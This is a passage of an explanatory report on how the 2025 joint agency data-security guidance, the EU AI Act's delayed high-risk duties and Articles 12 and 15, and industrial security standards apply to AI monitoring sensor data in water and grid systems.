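The joint guidance that American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published in May 2025 is voluntary and covers the origin and storage of data most thoroughly. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to track the origin of data in a signed, append-only ledger, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". They also recommend hashing and signing datasets, and encrypting stored data with modules that meet the American standard FIPS 140-3. They advise buyers of datasets and models to ask for a formal certificate that these contain no data known to be compromised.

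None of the guidance's ten general practices compares readings with physical laws. The document also advises that "suspicious data should not be stored". That may suit a downloaded dataset that contains malicious files, but it is bad advice for sensor readings. NASA, for example, could recalculate its ozone values only because it had kept the flagged measurements.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water. For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The stated reason is delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt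 unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

It is not always clear which systems count as safety components. Under the amended definition, software that only optimises performance does not count, but any system whose failure would endanger health or safety does. The model that sets the chlorine dose would probably qualify, even if its supplier sold it as a way to save chemicals. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page include AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network. For electricity grids, they include a system that detects anomalies in operating data to support critical decisions, but exclude one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check. From these examples, a supplier could reasonably conclude either that its learned detector is a safety component or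 that it is not.

Under the Act's logging duty, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes and to monitor the system in use. Detailed minimum contents, including some of the input data, apply only to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The water plant would therefore have no explicit duty to log each raw reading or the result of each check.

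Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. Suppliers can achieve this with backups, and where appropriate they must also take measures against data poisoning. The article does not mention physical plausibility, though an inspector could argue that a plant without a water balance isn't resilient enough. Its rule on attacks concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit "system vulnerabilities", which describes a hacker but fits poorly with an employee who has permission to change the readings, or a landowner who dries a field before the carbon measurement.

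The 2026 regulation also lets a system meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The supplier still has to show that the system is accurate and copes with faults.

Article 15 requires suppliers to declare their system's accuracy and the measure they used, but it does not prohibit misleading measures. A supplier could declare a point-adjusted score of 0.92 on SWaT, even though random alarms reach the same score.

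Some technical standards come closer to requiring checks on the data itself. NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures that the joint guidance refers to, includes checks on the format, range and permitted values of inputs, as well as cryptographic protection for logs. IEC 62443-3-3, an international standard for industrial control systems, requires them to validate the syntax and content of process inputs. A range check can satisfy the input provisions of both, although it would miss a tank-level reading stuck at a value within the permitted range. ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging by AI systems, was still in draft in 2025.

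Until a standard requires more, a buyer can write the missing tests into the purchase contract. For every input that can cause a wrong decision, the supplier would have to state the largest deviation that could go undetected and demonstrate that limit at the plant, with one check switched off as a control.
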